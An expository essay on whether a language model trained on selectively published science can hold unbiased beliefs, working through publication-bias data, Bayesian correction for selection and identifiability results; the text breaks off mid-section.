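# Whether a predictor of biased documents can hold unbiased beliefs about the world

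## What would it mean for a text predictor to hold unbiased beliefs?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on an enormous collection of documents, including scientific papers. These documents are an uneven sample of what happened in the world. For example, scientists usually write a paper when they find that a treatment works, but often don't when they find that it does nothing. A model that predicts papers well must therefore predict reports of success more often than success occurred. This doesn't settle whether the same model could also contain an accurate estimate of how often treatments work, counting the unpublished failures.

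### What training rewards

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, illustrate next-token prediction with the phrase "New Orleans is in". The model converts each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers, passes these lists through many successive computations called layers, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. A good model assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "banana". Training compares this prediction with the document's actual next token, then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to give that token a higher probability next time. Repeating this many times over a large part of the internet produces a text predictor.

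The adjustments push down a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write it as

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[-\log \hat p(x)\right]$$

Here $p$ is the distribution that the training documents come from, and $\hat p(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to document $x$, which is the product of the probabilities it gave to each token in turn. Surprising documents cost more. With logarithms to base 2, a document to which the model gave probability 1/2 adds one bit of loss, and a document at 1/8 adds three. A standard identity splits the loss in two:

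$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p)=H(p)+D(p\,\|\,\hat p)$$

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how unpredictable the documents are, and no model can reduce it. The relative entropy $D$ is zero when the two distributions agree and positive when they differ, so the loss is lowest when the model matches the distribution of documents exactly. Resnik (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, treats this as the definition of a good language model, one that faithfully approximates the text.

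No real model matches the distribution of documents exactly, and Kalai and colleagues note that doing so would take a prohibitive amount of data. But training does tend to correct the total probability a model gives to a class of documents. If that total is too high, scaling it down lowers the loss, and a sufficiently flexible model will drift towards the correction. Companies then usually train the model further on human ratings of its answers, which can move it away from the distribution of documents again.

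The formula contains no term for truth. Its target is the body of documents as people wrote them and kept them.

### A measured case of publication bias

Publication bias is the tendency for positive or striking results to be published more often than null results, which show no statistically significant effect. It is hard to measure because unpublished studies are hard to find. To study it, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, used the archive of Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation that runs survey experiments on representative samples of American adults. The archive covers the programme's experiments whether or not they were published. Peer reviewers also screen the proposals before any data are collected, so poor quality alone does not explain why some experiments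 went unpublished.

Franco and colleagues traced experiments from 2002 to 2012 and wrote to the researchers behind more than 100 for which they had found no paper. They were able to establish the results and publication status of 221 experiments. They classified the results by the experimenters' own interpretations: "strong" if the tests supported all or most of the hypotheses, "null" if all or most failed, and "mixed" otherwise.

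| Result | Experiments run | Published | Chance of publication | Share of experiments run | Share of published articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 91 | 56 | 62% | 41% | 53% |
| Mixed | 82 | 40 | 49% | 37% | 38% |
| Null | 48 | 10 | 21% | 22% | 9% |

In the experiments Franco and colleagues studied, strong results were about 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null ones. The gap arose mainly because researchers didn't write up their null results, rather than because journal editors rejected them. Researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results, against 4% of the strong ones, and among the experiments that were written up, there was no significant link between result and publication. Franco and colleagues also had detailed emails from 26 researchers who had not written up a null result, 15 of whom thought such results had no prospect of publication, even if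 they personally found them interesting.

The column headed "chance of publication" gives a selection rule, which is the probability that a result is published given what the result was. A body of documents filtered by such a rule is a selective record. The rule differs between fields, and Franco and colleagues suspect that theirs is relatively mild, since researchers who have worked to win a grant have more reason than most to publish. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a starker contrast from psychology, where 96% of standard papers reported positive results but only 44% of Registered Reports did, a format that guarantees publication whatever the outcome. Part of that gap may come from authors choosing Registered Reports for riskier hypotheses, a complication that the TESS comparison avoids.

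A text predictor that ignores the selection rule predicts published articles less accurately. Suppose one model has learned the proportions in the last column of the table and assigns a 9% probability to a null result in a TESS article. A second model assigns 22%, the correct rate for the experiments themselves. The second model's figures describe the research better, but its loss on published articles is about 0.09 bits per article higher, so training would push it towards the skewed figures. Lee hypothesises that language models inherit the literature's positive skew and that this may distort their judgement about which research directions are viable. Lee proposes an experiment to test this but reports no data.

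### Missing statements and false statements

A record can mislead even when every statement in it is true, because other true statements are missing. Publication bias misleads mainly through such omissions. Suppose that twenty teams test a useless drug, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. On average, one team will see a significant effect. If only that team publishes, its article may be accurate in every line, from the number of patients to the size of the measured difference. A reader who concludes that the drug works will be wrong because the other nineteen teams' results are missing. Something close to this happened in the TESS data, where two researchers whose experiments had failed later published support for their original hypotheses, using smaller convenience samples.

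Omission also happens within a single article. Franco and colleagues compared questionnaires with the articles based on them and counted an average of 8.7 outcome variables in the questionnaire and 5.5 in the article.

The distinction between false statements and missing results matters for a text predictor because another document in the training data usually contradicts a false statement, and the model has to account for the disagreement. An unpublished null result isn't in the training data, so it can't contradict anything there. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) makes the same point about AI systems that search the literature, which cannot retrieve null results that nobody indexed.

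Omission and scarcity cause different kinds of error. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-trained base model would make errors even if its training text contained none, because some facts follow no pattern and appear too rarely to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. These errors would have no consistent direction. A selective record could also be free of errors and describe thousands of studies in detail, yet still bias the estimates drawn from it in one direction.

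Some measures of the literature's reliability blend these problems. Chauhan defines a "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful, minus the share that are true or replicate. For psychology, these shares are roughly 92% and 36%, which gives a gap of 0.56. The gap is a useful warning about published claims that are false or fail to replicate, but it does not count unpublished studies, so it cannot replace the selection rule.

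Much of the experimental work on truth in language models uses statements known to be false, because testers need to know the right answer. Herrmann and Levinstein describe test sets built from sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". They exclude unsettled claims, such as "most people won't benefit from taking multi-vitamins". Those are the claims for which unpublished null results could change the answer, so a model's success on settled claims is only indirect evidence about how it handles publication bias.

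### Output, answer, encoding and report

Talk of what a model "thinks" about a scientific question tends to run together several things that can differ within one model.

A text predictor's output is what it writes by default. Given the opening of a published article on a TESS experiment, a well-trained predictor should continue with a null result about 9% of the time, because its task is to predict a published article. Its answer is what it writes when someone asks about the experiments themselves, including those outside the published record. The correct answer is that 22% of all 221 experiments had null results, as did 69% of the 45 that nobody wrote up. A model might give both figures when asked and still write abstracts with null results about 9% of the time.

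A model may correctly state the 40-point difference from Franco and colleagues' paper without using it to forecast the result of any particular experiment. Finding out whether it does requires looking at how the model encodes that information in its activations, the numbers passing through its layers. Researchers do this with probes, small classifiers they train to read a property such as truth from the activations. Resnik, who writes about social prejudice, stresses that a model's direct answers need not reflect its underlying representations. As evidence, he cites work by Hofmann and colleagues on models that had received extra training against bias. The models described African Americans favourably when asked, but still showed prejudice against speakers of African American English.

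Conversely, a model's activations can contain a good estimate that ordinary questions fail to bring out. The model's report is whatever someone can get it to state about its own encoding, by any method. AI safety researchers use the term "eliciting latent knowledge" for the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents as true, rather than what people would say or accept.

### A thin sense of "belief"

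Belief here means an internal state that tracks some fact and shapes the model's predictions across many contexts. The term implies nothing about consciousness. Herrmann and Levinstein similarly say that a model has something like beliefs if it internally marks claims as true or false, or with some degree of confidence, and uses those marks to decide what to write. They set four standards for such a state. It should be accurate on settled questions that the model should be able to answer. It should be coherent, so that high confidence in a claim goes with low confidence in its negation. The same method of reading it should work across subjects. Finally, the model must use it in producing its output. A memorised statistic about publication bias fails this last standard if it never affects the model's forecasts.

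One objection is that a program that only predicts sequences cannot believe anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses the goal of training with the means a model uses to reach it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet humans track the truth in some domains because doing so helped them reproduce. As they intend, their reply shows only that a prediction objective does not rule out beliefs, and gives no evidence that any given model has them.

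Smolin and Wilder (2026) provide behavioural evidence in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave each model 16 differently worded prompts about each of 500 cases, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then tested whether a single number per case, inferred from some of the responses, could predict the others. For highly capable models it could, with predictions scoring between 0.8 and 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Predictions for weaker models were much worse. In the best models, the probability a model gave when asked directly captured over 90% of what the inferred number could predict.

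One of their three subject areas was forecasting the results of social science experiments, some of them from TESS, so capable models do seem to hold something like beliefs about the kind of study that Franco and colleagues followed. Those beliefs could still be biased, because a model that overestimated every effect could do so consistently across all 16 prompts and score just as well. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise defines beliefs by their effect on behaviour, whether or not they are correct.

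An unbiased belief is a probability that is right for all the studies conducted, not only the published ones. A model can hold such a belief without knowing the result of each unpublished study. For example, it would qualify if it assigned a 22% chance of a null result to a TESS experiment it knew nothing else about.

### The question in exact form

Write $f(r)$ for the share of all conducted studies that had result $r$, and $s(r)$ for the selection rule. The share of published studies with result $r$ is then

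$$g(r)=\frac{f(r)\,s(r)}{\sum_{r'} f(r')\,s(r')}$$

For null results in the TESS data, this is 0.217 × 0.208 ÷ 0.480, or about 0.094. The chance of a null result is 9% given that an article exists and 22% given only that someone ran the experiment, so the two percentages do not conflict.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares a model's training data to images from a camera pointed at the world, where the "camera" is the whole process by which events turn into collected text. It argues that a good predictor has to model both the world and the camera. In these terms, $f$ describes the world and $s$ is part of the camera. But training scores the model only on $g$, so a model could learn $g$ without ever separating $f$ from $s$. The documents also may not contain enough information to separate them correctly, a problem that Bayesian methods for correcting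 selection address.

Can one model give results the probability $g(r)$ in the documents it predicts, and also have a state, used in its other predictions, that gives them the probability $f(r)$ in the studies people actually ran?

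## What can be inferred about the facts from a selectively published record?

For a predictor that knows the selection rule, inferring the facts from published studies is ordinary probability. Let $\theta$ stand for a possible fact, such as "this treatment works", and let $f(r\mid\theta)$ be the chance that a study has result $r$ if $\theta$ is the case. As before, $s(r)$ is the selection rule. A reader who has seen some published studies should expect result $r$ from the next published one with probability

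$$P(r\mid\text{published})=\sum_{\theta}P(\theta\mid\text{record})\,\frac{f(r\mid\theta)\,s(r)}{\sum_{r'}f(r'\mid\theta)\,s(r')}$$

The fraction is the earlier formula for published shares, now applied to one possible fact at a time. The weight in front of it, $P(\theta\mid\text{record})$, is the reader's belief in that fact after reading the record. For the next study that anyone conducts, printed or not, the selection rule drops out:

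$$P(r\mid\text{conducted})=\sum_{\theta}P(\theta\mid\text{record})\,f(r\mid\theta)$$

The same beliefs appear in both formulas, so a predictor can forecast a skewed literature and still hold an unbiased belief, as long as it keeps the belief and the selection rule as separate terms.

### Three positive studies

Suppose a treatment works with prior probability 0.5. A study of it comes out positive with probability 0.8 if the treatment works and 0.05 if it doesn't. Journals publish every positive result but only 5% of null results. Three studies have been published, all positive.

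Suppose three published trials of a treatment are all positive, and each trial had a 0.8 chance of a positive result if the treatment works and a 0.05 chance if it doesn't. A reader who takes the results at face value would count each one as 0.8 ÷ 0.05 = 16 times as likely if the treatment works. If the reader started at even odds, the three results together would bring the odds that it works to 16³, or 4,096 to 1.

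The corrected calculation uses the probability that a *published* study is positive. If the treatment works, 0.8 of all studies are published as positives and 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 as nulls, so positives make up 0.8 ÷ 0.81 = 0.988 of published studies. If it doesn't work, 0.05 are published as positives and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 as nulls, so positives make up 0.05 ÷ 0.0975 = 0.513. Each published positive therefore multiplies the odds that the treatment works by only 0.988 ÷ 0.513 = 1.93. From even odds, three of them give about 7.1 to 1, or a probability of 0.88.

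That belief yields two forecasts:

- The next published study is positive with probability 0.88 × 0.988 + 0.12 × 0.513 = 0.93.
- The next conducted study is positive with probability 0.88 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.05 = 0.71.

The reader who takes the published record at face value is almost certain that the treatment works and would answer 0.80 both times, which is too high for the studies people run and too low for the ones they read.

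The correction also makes a published null count for more. It divides the odds by about 39, rather than the 4.75 it would at face value, because when only 5% of nulls are published, seeing one suggests that many others went unpublished. Adding one such null to the three positives would lower the belief from 0.88 to 0.15.

These figures are based on the assumption that the number of published studies is uninformative, which would be right if, for example, research teams had kept running studies until three were in print. If the reader knows how many studies the teams ran, the answer can be very different. Since journals print every positive result in this example, any unpublished study must have had a null result, and each one multiplies the odds by 0.2 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.21.

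| Studies run | Unpublished nulls | Odds that the treatment works | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 4,096 to 1 | 0.9998 |
| 5 | 2 | 182 to 1 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 4 | 8 to 1 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 5 | 1.7 to 1 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.075 to 1 | 0.07 |

If ten studies were run, the treatment probably doesn't work, even though all three published studies support it. Taking those three at face value gives the correct answer only if no other studies were run.

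### Readers who do not correct for selection

*Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models a research community that takes its literature at face value. Researchers repeatedly test one claim, and each test comes out positive or negative. Readers know the tests' error rates and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, but they assume that every result is published. Testing stops when the community's belief in the claim rises above a threshold for accepting it as fact or falls below a threshold for rejecting it.

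The community almost always accepted true claims. Whether it accepted false ones depended heavily on how many negative results were published. With the error rates in the example above, it accepted many false claims as fact when negative results were less than 20 to 30% as likely to be published as positive ones. The exact threshold depended on how much evidence the community required.

A calculation with the same numbers shows why. Suppose the treatment is useless and journals print 5% of nulls. About 51% of published studies will then be positive. A reader who takes the record at face value expects 5% positives from a useless treatment and 80% from a working one, so 51% suggests that the treatment works. If there are twenty published studies, ten positive and ten null, this reader gets odds of about 190,000 to 1 that it works. A reader who knows the selection rule can use the same studies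 to reject that claim, because an even split is about what a useless treatment would produce under the rule. This reader gets odds of more than ten trillion to 1 against the treatment working.

Demanding more evidence before accepting a claim may not help a reader who takes published results at face value. In the model, each published positive result raises the reader's log odds that the claim is true by a fixed amount, and each published negative result lowers them by a smaller fixed amount. If few enough negative results are published, the average publication strengthens belief in a false claim. With these error rates, that happens when journals print fewer than about 9% of negative results. A stricter threshold takes more publications to reach, so chance matters less and the average effect of a publication matters more. Nissen and colleagues found that with a high false positive rate of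 25%, stricter standards led communities to accept more false claims unless journals printed at least about 30% of negative results.

P-hacking, such as trying several analyses and reporting the one that gives a significant result, makes the problem worse by producing more false positives. If 25% of tests of false claims come out positive but readers believe the rate is 5%, communities can accept false claims even when every negative result is published.

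A selectively published record is less misleading if negative results become easier to publish as a claim gains acceptance. This can happen because journals favor surprising results, and a negative result about a widely believed claim is surprising. Nissen and colleagues give the example of the hypothesis in evolutionary biology that bodily symmetry goes with attractiveness and mating success. The first papers all reported strong associations, and negative findings became more common later. When they modeled the chance of publishing a negative result as rising with belief in the claim, communities accepted far fewer false claims in many of the scenarios they tried.

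The model leaves out several things that protect real science. Researchers may abandon a doubtful claim before settling it, and an accepted falsehood eventually clashes with other findings. Where an effect could go in either direction, false positives will point both ways, and a literature review would reveal the disagreement. The model also makes the strong assumption that readers don't correct for publication bias. Nissen and colleagues defend this partly by arguing that a researcher usually cannot accurately estimate how much publication bias a field has.

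### Why counting positive results is not enough

Suppose 92% of the studies in a literature are positive. Perhaps journals print everything and 92% of all studies succeed. Or perhaps journals print all positives and 5% of nulls. To recover the true share in that case, take the published odds, 0.92 ÷ 0.08 = 11.5, and multiply by 0.05 to get 0.575. That corresponds to a success rate of 0.575 ÷ 1.575, or about 36.5%. Both accounts predict exactly the same published share, as do countless others in between. (The resemblance to the 36% in Chauhan's null result gap is an accident of choosing 5%.)

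The 92% is realistic, since it matches Chauhan's figure for psychology. *Preventing the ends from justifying the means*, an article on peer review, cites a 1959 survey of four journals in which 97% of the articles that used significance tests had a positive result.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the kind at hand would determine its value. The selection rule is not identifiable from counts of positive and null results alone. A million more papers would make the 92% figure more precise but leave the success rate as uncertain as before. If journals printed no null results, every published study would be positive whatever the facts, and the three positives in the worked example would leave the odds at 1 to 1.

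Besides whether its result was positive, a scientific paper usually reports an estimate of the size of the effect and a standard error, which measures how far chance alone would typically move that estimate. Larger samples have smaller standard errors. The published estimates and standard errors provide some evidence of the selection rule.

### What breaks the tie

Dividing an estimate by its standard error gives a z-statistic. By convention, a result is significant at the 5% level if its z-statistic is above 1.96 or below −1.96. Sampling error gives each study's z-statistic a bell-shaped distribution, so the z-statistics of all the studies people conduct must form a smooth distribution, whatever the true effects are. A sudden jump at 1.96 in the published results is therefore a sign of selective publication. *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, a working paper by Andrews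 and Kasy (2017), shows that the size of the jump gives the ratio of the publication probabilities on either side. If a literature contains 100 results just above the threshold and 10 in an equally narrow band just below it, then results just below it are a tenth as likely to be published as those just above. Applying that ratio to insignificant results further from the threshold takes an extra assumption, for instance that all insignificant results have the same chance of publication.

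The relation between effect size and sample size is another clue to selection. A study with a standard error of 0.1 needs an estimate of about 0.2 to be significant, while a study with a standard error of 0.5 needs nearly 1. If significant results are more likely to be published, the published small studies will report larger effects on average than the large ones. Without selection, estimates from small studies would normally vary more but have the same average. However, small studies could also show larger effects because researchers chose small samples when they had good reason to expect a large effect, so this explanation has to be ruled out.

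Replications avoid that difficulty. Someone could repeat every published study with the same method and sample size and report every result. Without selection, "positive, then null" would be exactly as common as "null, then positive", because the original and the repeat are interchangeable. But selection applies only to the original. If journals print all positive originals and 5% of null ones, "positive, then null" will appear twenty times as often as the reverse among published pairs. Readers can infer the selection rule from this ratio without knowing which treatments work.

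A low rate of successful replication doesn't by itself show selection. Andrews and Kasy point out that if every true effect were zero, only 2.5% of significant results would be significant again in the same direction, even if journals printed everything. The evidence of selection is an asymmetry between original studies and their replications, in which a significant original with an insignificant replication is more common than the reverse.

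Study registries, in which researchers record a study before its results are known, show what is missing from the published record. Nissen and colleagues cite an analysis of antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Of 38 positive trials, 37 were published as positive. Of 24 negative trials, 3 were published as negative and another 5 were recast as positive. In the registry, 61% of the 62 trials were positive, but 42 of the 45 published reports, or 93%, presented a positive result. Because selection can involve recasting results as well as omitting them, a formula that accounts only for missing studies would count those five trials as positive.

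### What Andrews and Kasy proved

*Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2019), the published version of the work, formalizes two of these clues as theorems. In its model, each study has a true effect drawn from an unknown distribution. The study's estimate follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around that effect, with a known standard error, and the study's chance of being published depends only on its z-statistic.

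One theorem uses only published estimates and their standard errors. It assumes that true effects are unrelated to standard errors across all the studies conducted, and that the standard errors of published studies vary over some continuous range. Under these assumptions, the published record identifies the selection rule up to a constant factor, and the whole distribution of true effects, including those in unpublished studies. The other theorem uses replications. It drops the assumption about standard errors, but requires that the decision to publish the original didn't depend on the replication's result. Neither theorem assumes a particular shape for the selection rule or the distribution of effects.

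So a selective record can, in principle, reveal both the facts and the filter it passed through.

The phrase "up to a constant factor" means that the record shows how much more likely a positive is than a null to be published, but not how likely either is. Printing all positives and 5% of nulls produces the same mix of results as printing 20% of positives and 1% of nulls, but five times as many papers. For most corrections this makes no difference. In the worked example, the belief after three published positives is 0.88 under both rules. But a reader who knows how many studies were run can use that number only if they also know the absolute chances of publication. If ten were run, the odds that the treatment works are 0.075 to 1 under the first rule, because the seven missing studies must all be nulls, and above 1,300 to 1 under the second, because the missing studies could easily include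 positives.

Andrews and Kasy applied their methods to several literatures. Because the samples were small, they used simplified selection rules in which the probability of publication changes only at the usual significance thresholds.

| Literature | Data | Chance of publishing an insignificant result, relative to a significant one |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory economics | 18 studies with replications | 2.9% (3.8% without using the replications) |
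| Laboratory psychology | 73 studies with replications | 0.9% if z is below 1.64; 20.5% if z is between 1.64 and 1.96 |
| Minimum wage and employment | About 1,000 estimates from 37 studies | About 30%, relative to significant job losses |

In economics, the two methods gave similar answers despite resting on different assumptions, which is some reason to trust the one that needs only published papers. After correction, 12 of the 18 economics studies had 95% confidence intervals that included zero, up from 2.

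The 2.9% estimate exaggerates how often economists leave null results unpublished, because the replicators had picked the most important significant finding from each paper. It therefore measures the chance that a result was both published and chosen as a headline finding. In the TESS data, where Franco and colleagues could see the unpublished results, nulls were about a third as likely to be published as strong results, which is much closer to the estimate for minimum-wage studies.

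Correcting for selection also makes a large difference in the minimum-wage literature. An uncorrected average implies that a 10% rise in the minimum wage reduces employment by about 0.4%. After correcting for selection, Andrews and Kasy put the average reduction at about 0.2%, which is still statistically different from zero.

Identifiability means that unlimited data would determine the answer, but real literatures can be tiny. With 22 estimates of how mass deworming affects children's weight, the method suggested that insignificant results were 2.5 times as likely to be included as significant ones. The standard error of that figure was 1.9, so the data were compatible with no selection.

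### One shared fact or many separate ones

The right size of the correction also depends on whether the studies in a record concern the same fact. Andrews and Kasy work through two extreme cases in their online supplement, and the numbers from the earlier example illustrate both.

Suppose a reader finds one positive study. If every study tests the same treatment, and the number of studies in print is uninformative, the corrected odds that the treatment works are 1.9 to 1. If instead each study tests a different treatment, and the reader knows that half of all the treatments tested work, the correct odds are 16 to 1, the same as if the reader took the study at face value. Treatments that work produce publishable results 8.3 times as often as those that don't, so they are over-represented in print. This exactly offsets the correction for selective publication, since 8.3 × 1.93 = 16.

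The cancellation requires the reader to know the success rate among *all* treatments tested. Estimating that rate by counting published successes would reintroduce the bias. Some of the papers a text predictor learns from test the same drug and others test thousands of different ones, so no single discount on positive results would be right for all of them.

### When publication depends on more than the result

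The theorems correct only for selection. If the studies share a flaw, such as an unmeasured confounding factor, the corrected estimate will have the same flaw.

Inference is harder when publication depends on the true effect as well as the reported result. This can happen when a referee sees robustness checks that carry information about the true effect but never reach the published paper. Andrews and Kasy show in the working paper that replications then still identify how selection distorts the published results for any given true effect, but no longer identify the distribution of true effects across all studies. If a certain size of effect were half as common and twice as likely to be published, the data would look no different, so the ambiguity is like that of the 92%.

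P-hacking can also violate the theorems' assumption that the estimates researchers report differ only by chance from those they first obtained. The model still covers researchers who run many independent analyses and submit only the significant ones, because each discarded analysis counts as an unpublished study. It does not cover small adjustments to a single analysis.

*Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (Cai, Pernoud and Xu, 2026) extends the model to cover both. Fast p-hacking means repeating the whole experiment until it succeeds, and slow p-hacking means nudging an estimate over the threshold, for example by redefining which data points are outliers. Fast p-hacking always increases the bias in published estimates. Slow p-hacking increases it when selection is weak but can reduce it when selection is strong. Under strong selection, the estimates published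 without p-hacking are mostly lucky overestimates well beyond the threshold, so a nudged estimate, which lands only just past it, lowers the published average.

When Cai and colleagues include p-hacking in their model, they can still identify the distribution of true effects, but only by adding a normality assumption. Their estimates suggest that p-hacking offset as much as 54% of the selection bias in research on behavioural nudges, and increased the bias by 27% in research on development aid and growth. They regard this evidence as suggestive, but it means that two literatures with equally strict journals could need quite different corrections.

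### A Bayesian reader who learns the facts and the filter together

Heesen and Bright (2025), in *Publication bias is bad for science if not necessarily scientists*, ask what publication bias does to an ideal reader. Their scientist wants to learn an average effect $\theta$. Each study gives an estimate $X$ with a normal distribution around $\theta$ and a known variance. Journals print a study only if $X$ is further from zero than some threshold $k$, and the scientist knows this. After seeing one published estimate, the correct belief is proportional to the face-value belief divided by the chance that a study would have reached print:

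$$P(\theta\mid x,\text{published})\;\propto\;\frac{P_{\text{face value}}(\theta\mid x)}{P(|X|>k\mid\theta)}$$

The denominator is smallest at $\theta=0$, so the correction shifts belief towards zero. For a study with a z-statistic of 2.5, the face-value evidence favours a true effect of that size over no effect by 23 to 1. A study of such an effect would be published 71% of the time and a study of a zero effect 5% of the time, so the corrected evidence is only 1.6 to 1. For a z-statistic of 5, the corrected evidence is still over 13,000 to 1. Andrews and Kasy similarly advise readers to discount results with a z-statistic around 2 and leave those above 4 more or less alone.

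As published studies accumulate, the informed scientist's belief converges on the true effect, while the naive reader's converges on a value too far from zero. The informed scientist does not need to see any null results, because where the published estimates fall depends on the true effect. If the effect is zero, they cluster just outside the threshold on both sides, and if it is large, they cluster around its true value. In the yes-or-no record, by contrast, nothing could be learned from a literature without nulls.

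Heesen and Bright relax the strong assumption that the scientist knows the exact selection rule. A scientist who starts by assigning probabilities to a range of possible rules can learn the rule and the effect together from the distribution of the published estimates. The scientist still converges on the truth in typical cases with fairly simple models, but may not in models with infinitely many parameters.

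Such a scientist would remain uncertain for a long time. The method also generally fails for someone whose starting assumptions rule out the form of bias actually present. For example, a reader who allows for unpublished null results but assigns no probability to p-hacking may grow steadily more confident in a wrong answer.

Heesen and Bright also prove that an ideal scientist may sometimes prefer a biased literature. If reading each study takes effort, only the direction of the effect matters, and journals set a high enough threshold, one extreme result is worth more than the full set. They call this case contrived. In simulations where the scientist estimated the size of the effect, publishing everything generally gave better results when reading took a realistic amount of effort, and naive readers benefited most.

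Their case for reform depends on those naive readers. Society gets much of the benefit of science through journalists, civil servants and other go-betweens, who rarely know how a field decides what to publish. A text predictor is trained on far more of the literature than any of them reads, including papers about publication bias itself, so it has better material for learning the selection rule. However, its training may or may not reward learning that rule.

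## Does training on text reward keeping facts and selection apart?

A model could predict the published TESS articles in two ways. It could store the shares of strong, mixed and null results among the published articles. Or it could store the shares among all the experiments, along with the chance that each kind of result gets published, and combine the two whenever it predicts an article. Both methods would give any given article the same probability, and therefore the same loss, so training on these articles alone would never push a model from the first method towards the second.

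### Identical predictions, different internals

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, study how much two models can differ inside while making identical predictions. In the models they consider, the text so far, $x$, becomes a list of numbers $\mathbf f(x)$. Each possible next token $y$ has its own list $\mathbf g(y)$, and the model's prediction is

$$p(y\mid x)\propto\exp\left(\mathbf f(x)\cdot\mathbf g(y)\right)$$

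Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, fit this description. Some directions in $\mathbf f(x)$ may have no effect on the relative scores of the tokens. Two models can make identical predictions while holding completely different information in those directions.

The directions that do affect predictions can vary much less. Marconato and colleagues prove that they must match in the two models, up to a linear transformation. Under suitable conditions, certain properties therefore hold either in every model that makes the same predictions or in none. For example, suppose a question such as "Is the text written in English?" is added to the end of each text. If a linear boundary separates the texts for which one model would answer yes from those for which it would answer no, the same is true of every model that makes the same predictions.

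The two models of the TESS articles are therefore equivalent only on a corpus of published results. If the corpus also includes papers that give the true failure rate, a good model has to predict that rate too, though it could do so by memorising the number.

Real models only come close to the lowest possible loss, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen and Marconato, 2025) proves that two models can come arbitrarily close to it and still have dissimilar representations. The paper also reports this in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, though wider networks in its synthetic experiments had more similar representations. A low loss is therefore weak evidence about how a model stores what it has learned.

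### Why many sources favour separation

The case for separation starts from the fact that a real corpus has many sources with different selection rules. Suppose it covers 1,000 treatments and 50 journals, and each article reports only whether its result was positive. For treatment $i$, let $a_i$ be the log odds of a positive result among all the studies people run. For journal $j$, let $b_j$ be the log of the ratio between its chance of printing a positive and its chance of printing a null. The share $g_{ij}$ of positives among that journal's articles on that treatment then satisfies

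$$\log\frac{g_{ij}}{1-g_{ij}}=a_i+b_j$$

With 1,000 treatments and 50 journals, a model needs 50,000 numbers to store every treatment's record in every journal, but only 1,050 to store treatments and journals separately. With a single journal, the counts are 1,000 and 1,001, so storing them separately saves nothing.

Keeping facts and selection apart also helps a model predict combinations it has never seen. If a treatment succeeds in 30% of studies but has appeared only in a journal that prints all positive results and 5% of nulls, about 90% of its published results are positive. In a second journal that prints everything, a model that expects 90% positive results will have a log loss about 1.4 bits higher per article than a model that expects 30%.

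However, the formula doesn't determine the overall level of the $a_i$, because adding the same amount to every $a_i$ and subtracting it from every $b_j$ changes no prediction. A model could therefore get every difference between journals right and still encode all the treatments as more effective than they are. A journal that prints everything would determine that level, because its $b_j$ is zero and its articles show the facts directly. Some real sources come close to this, such as Registered Reports and drug registries. Effect sizes and standard errors can also help, as in Andrews and Kasy's method.

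The reward may also be small. If one article in a thousand comes from the journal that prints everything, the 1.4 bits saved on each average only 0.0014 bits per article across the corpus. Learning many other regularities in text would lower the loss more.

Training also doesn't always find the compact solution. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) compare transformers with Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the sky accurately using a convoluted model with the Earth at the centre. A transformer can look back at any earlier token in its context, so it doesn't need to compress those tokens into a short summary. Teoh and colleagues add a second training objective, which is to predict the network's own next internal state. They prove that a network that fully meets both objectives forms such a summary. Ordinary next-token prediction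 doesn't guarantee this.

### Resnik's case against

Resnik argues that a model trained only on the distribution of text has no basis for telling different kinds of regularity apart. His example is the word "nurse". Nurses are healthcare workers by definition. They are also likely to wear blue at work and to wear a dress on formal occasions, but those are facts about present-day society. In many contexts it would be wrong to guess from a dress that someone at a party is a nurse. All three facts reach the model in the same form, as patterns in the words that occur around "nurse".

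The argument also applies to a drug whose name often appears near the word "effective". The drug may work, or journals may be rejecting studies in which it failed, and either could produce the same pattern of words.

But Resnik's example rests partly on a moral distinction between acceptable and unacceptable inferences, which may not affect word frequencies. Selection does affect them when it differs between sources, because a drug's published record then varies from journal to journal while its effectiveness stays the same. Resnik also says it would be shocking if models that approximate human text so well did not capture important parts of the hidden process that produces it. People's decisions about what to publish are part of that process.

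He admits that he has no proof that models lack the distinctions he describes. He asks anyone who disagrees for a convincing counter-argument or evidence other than a model's direct answers. Experiments on small networks provide some evidence of that kind.

### What an optimal predictor has to keep track of

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. These are imaginary machines with a few hidden states. At each step, the machine moves to a new state (or stays where it is) and emits a token, with fixed probabilities. An observer who knows how the machine works but sees only its tokens usually can't tell which state it is in. The best such an observer can do is to keep a probability for each state, called a belief state, and update it after every token $x$:

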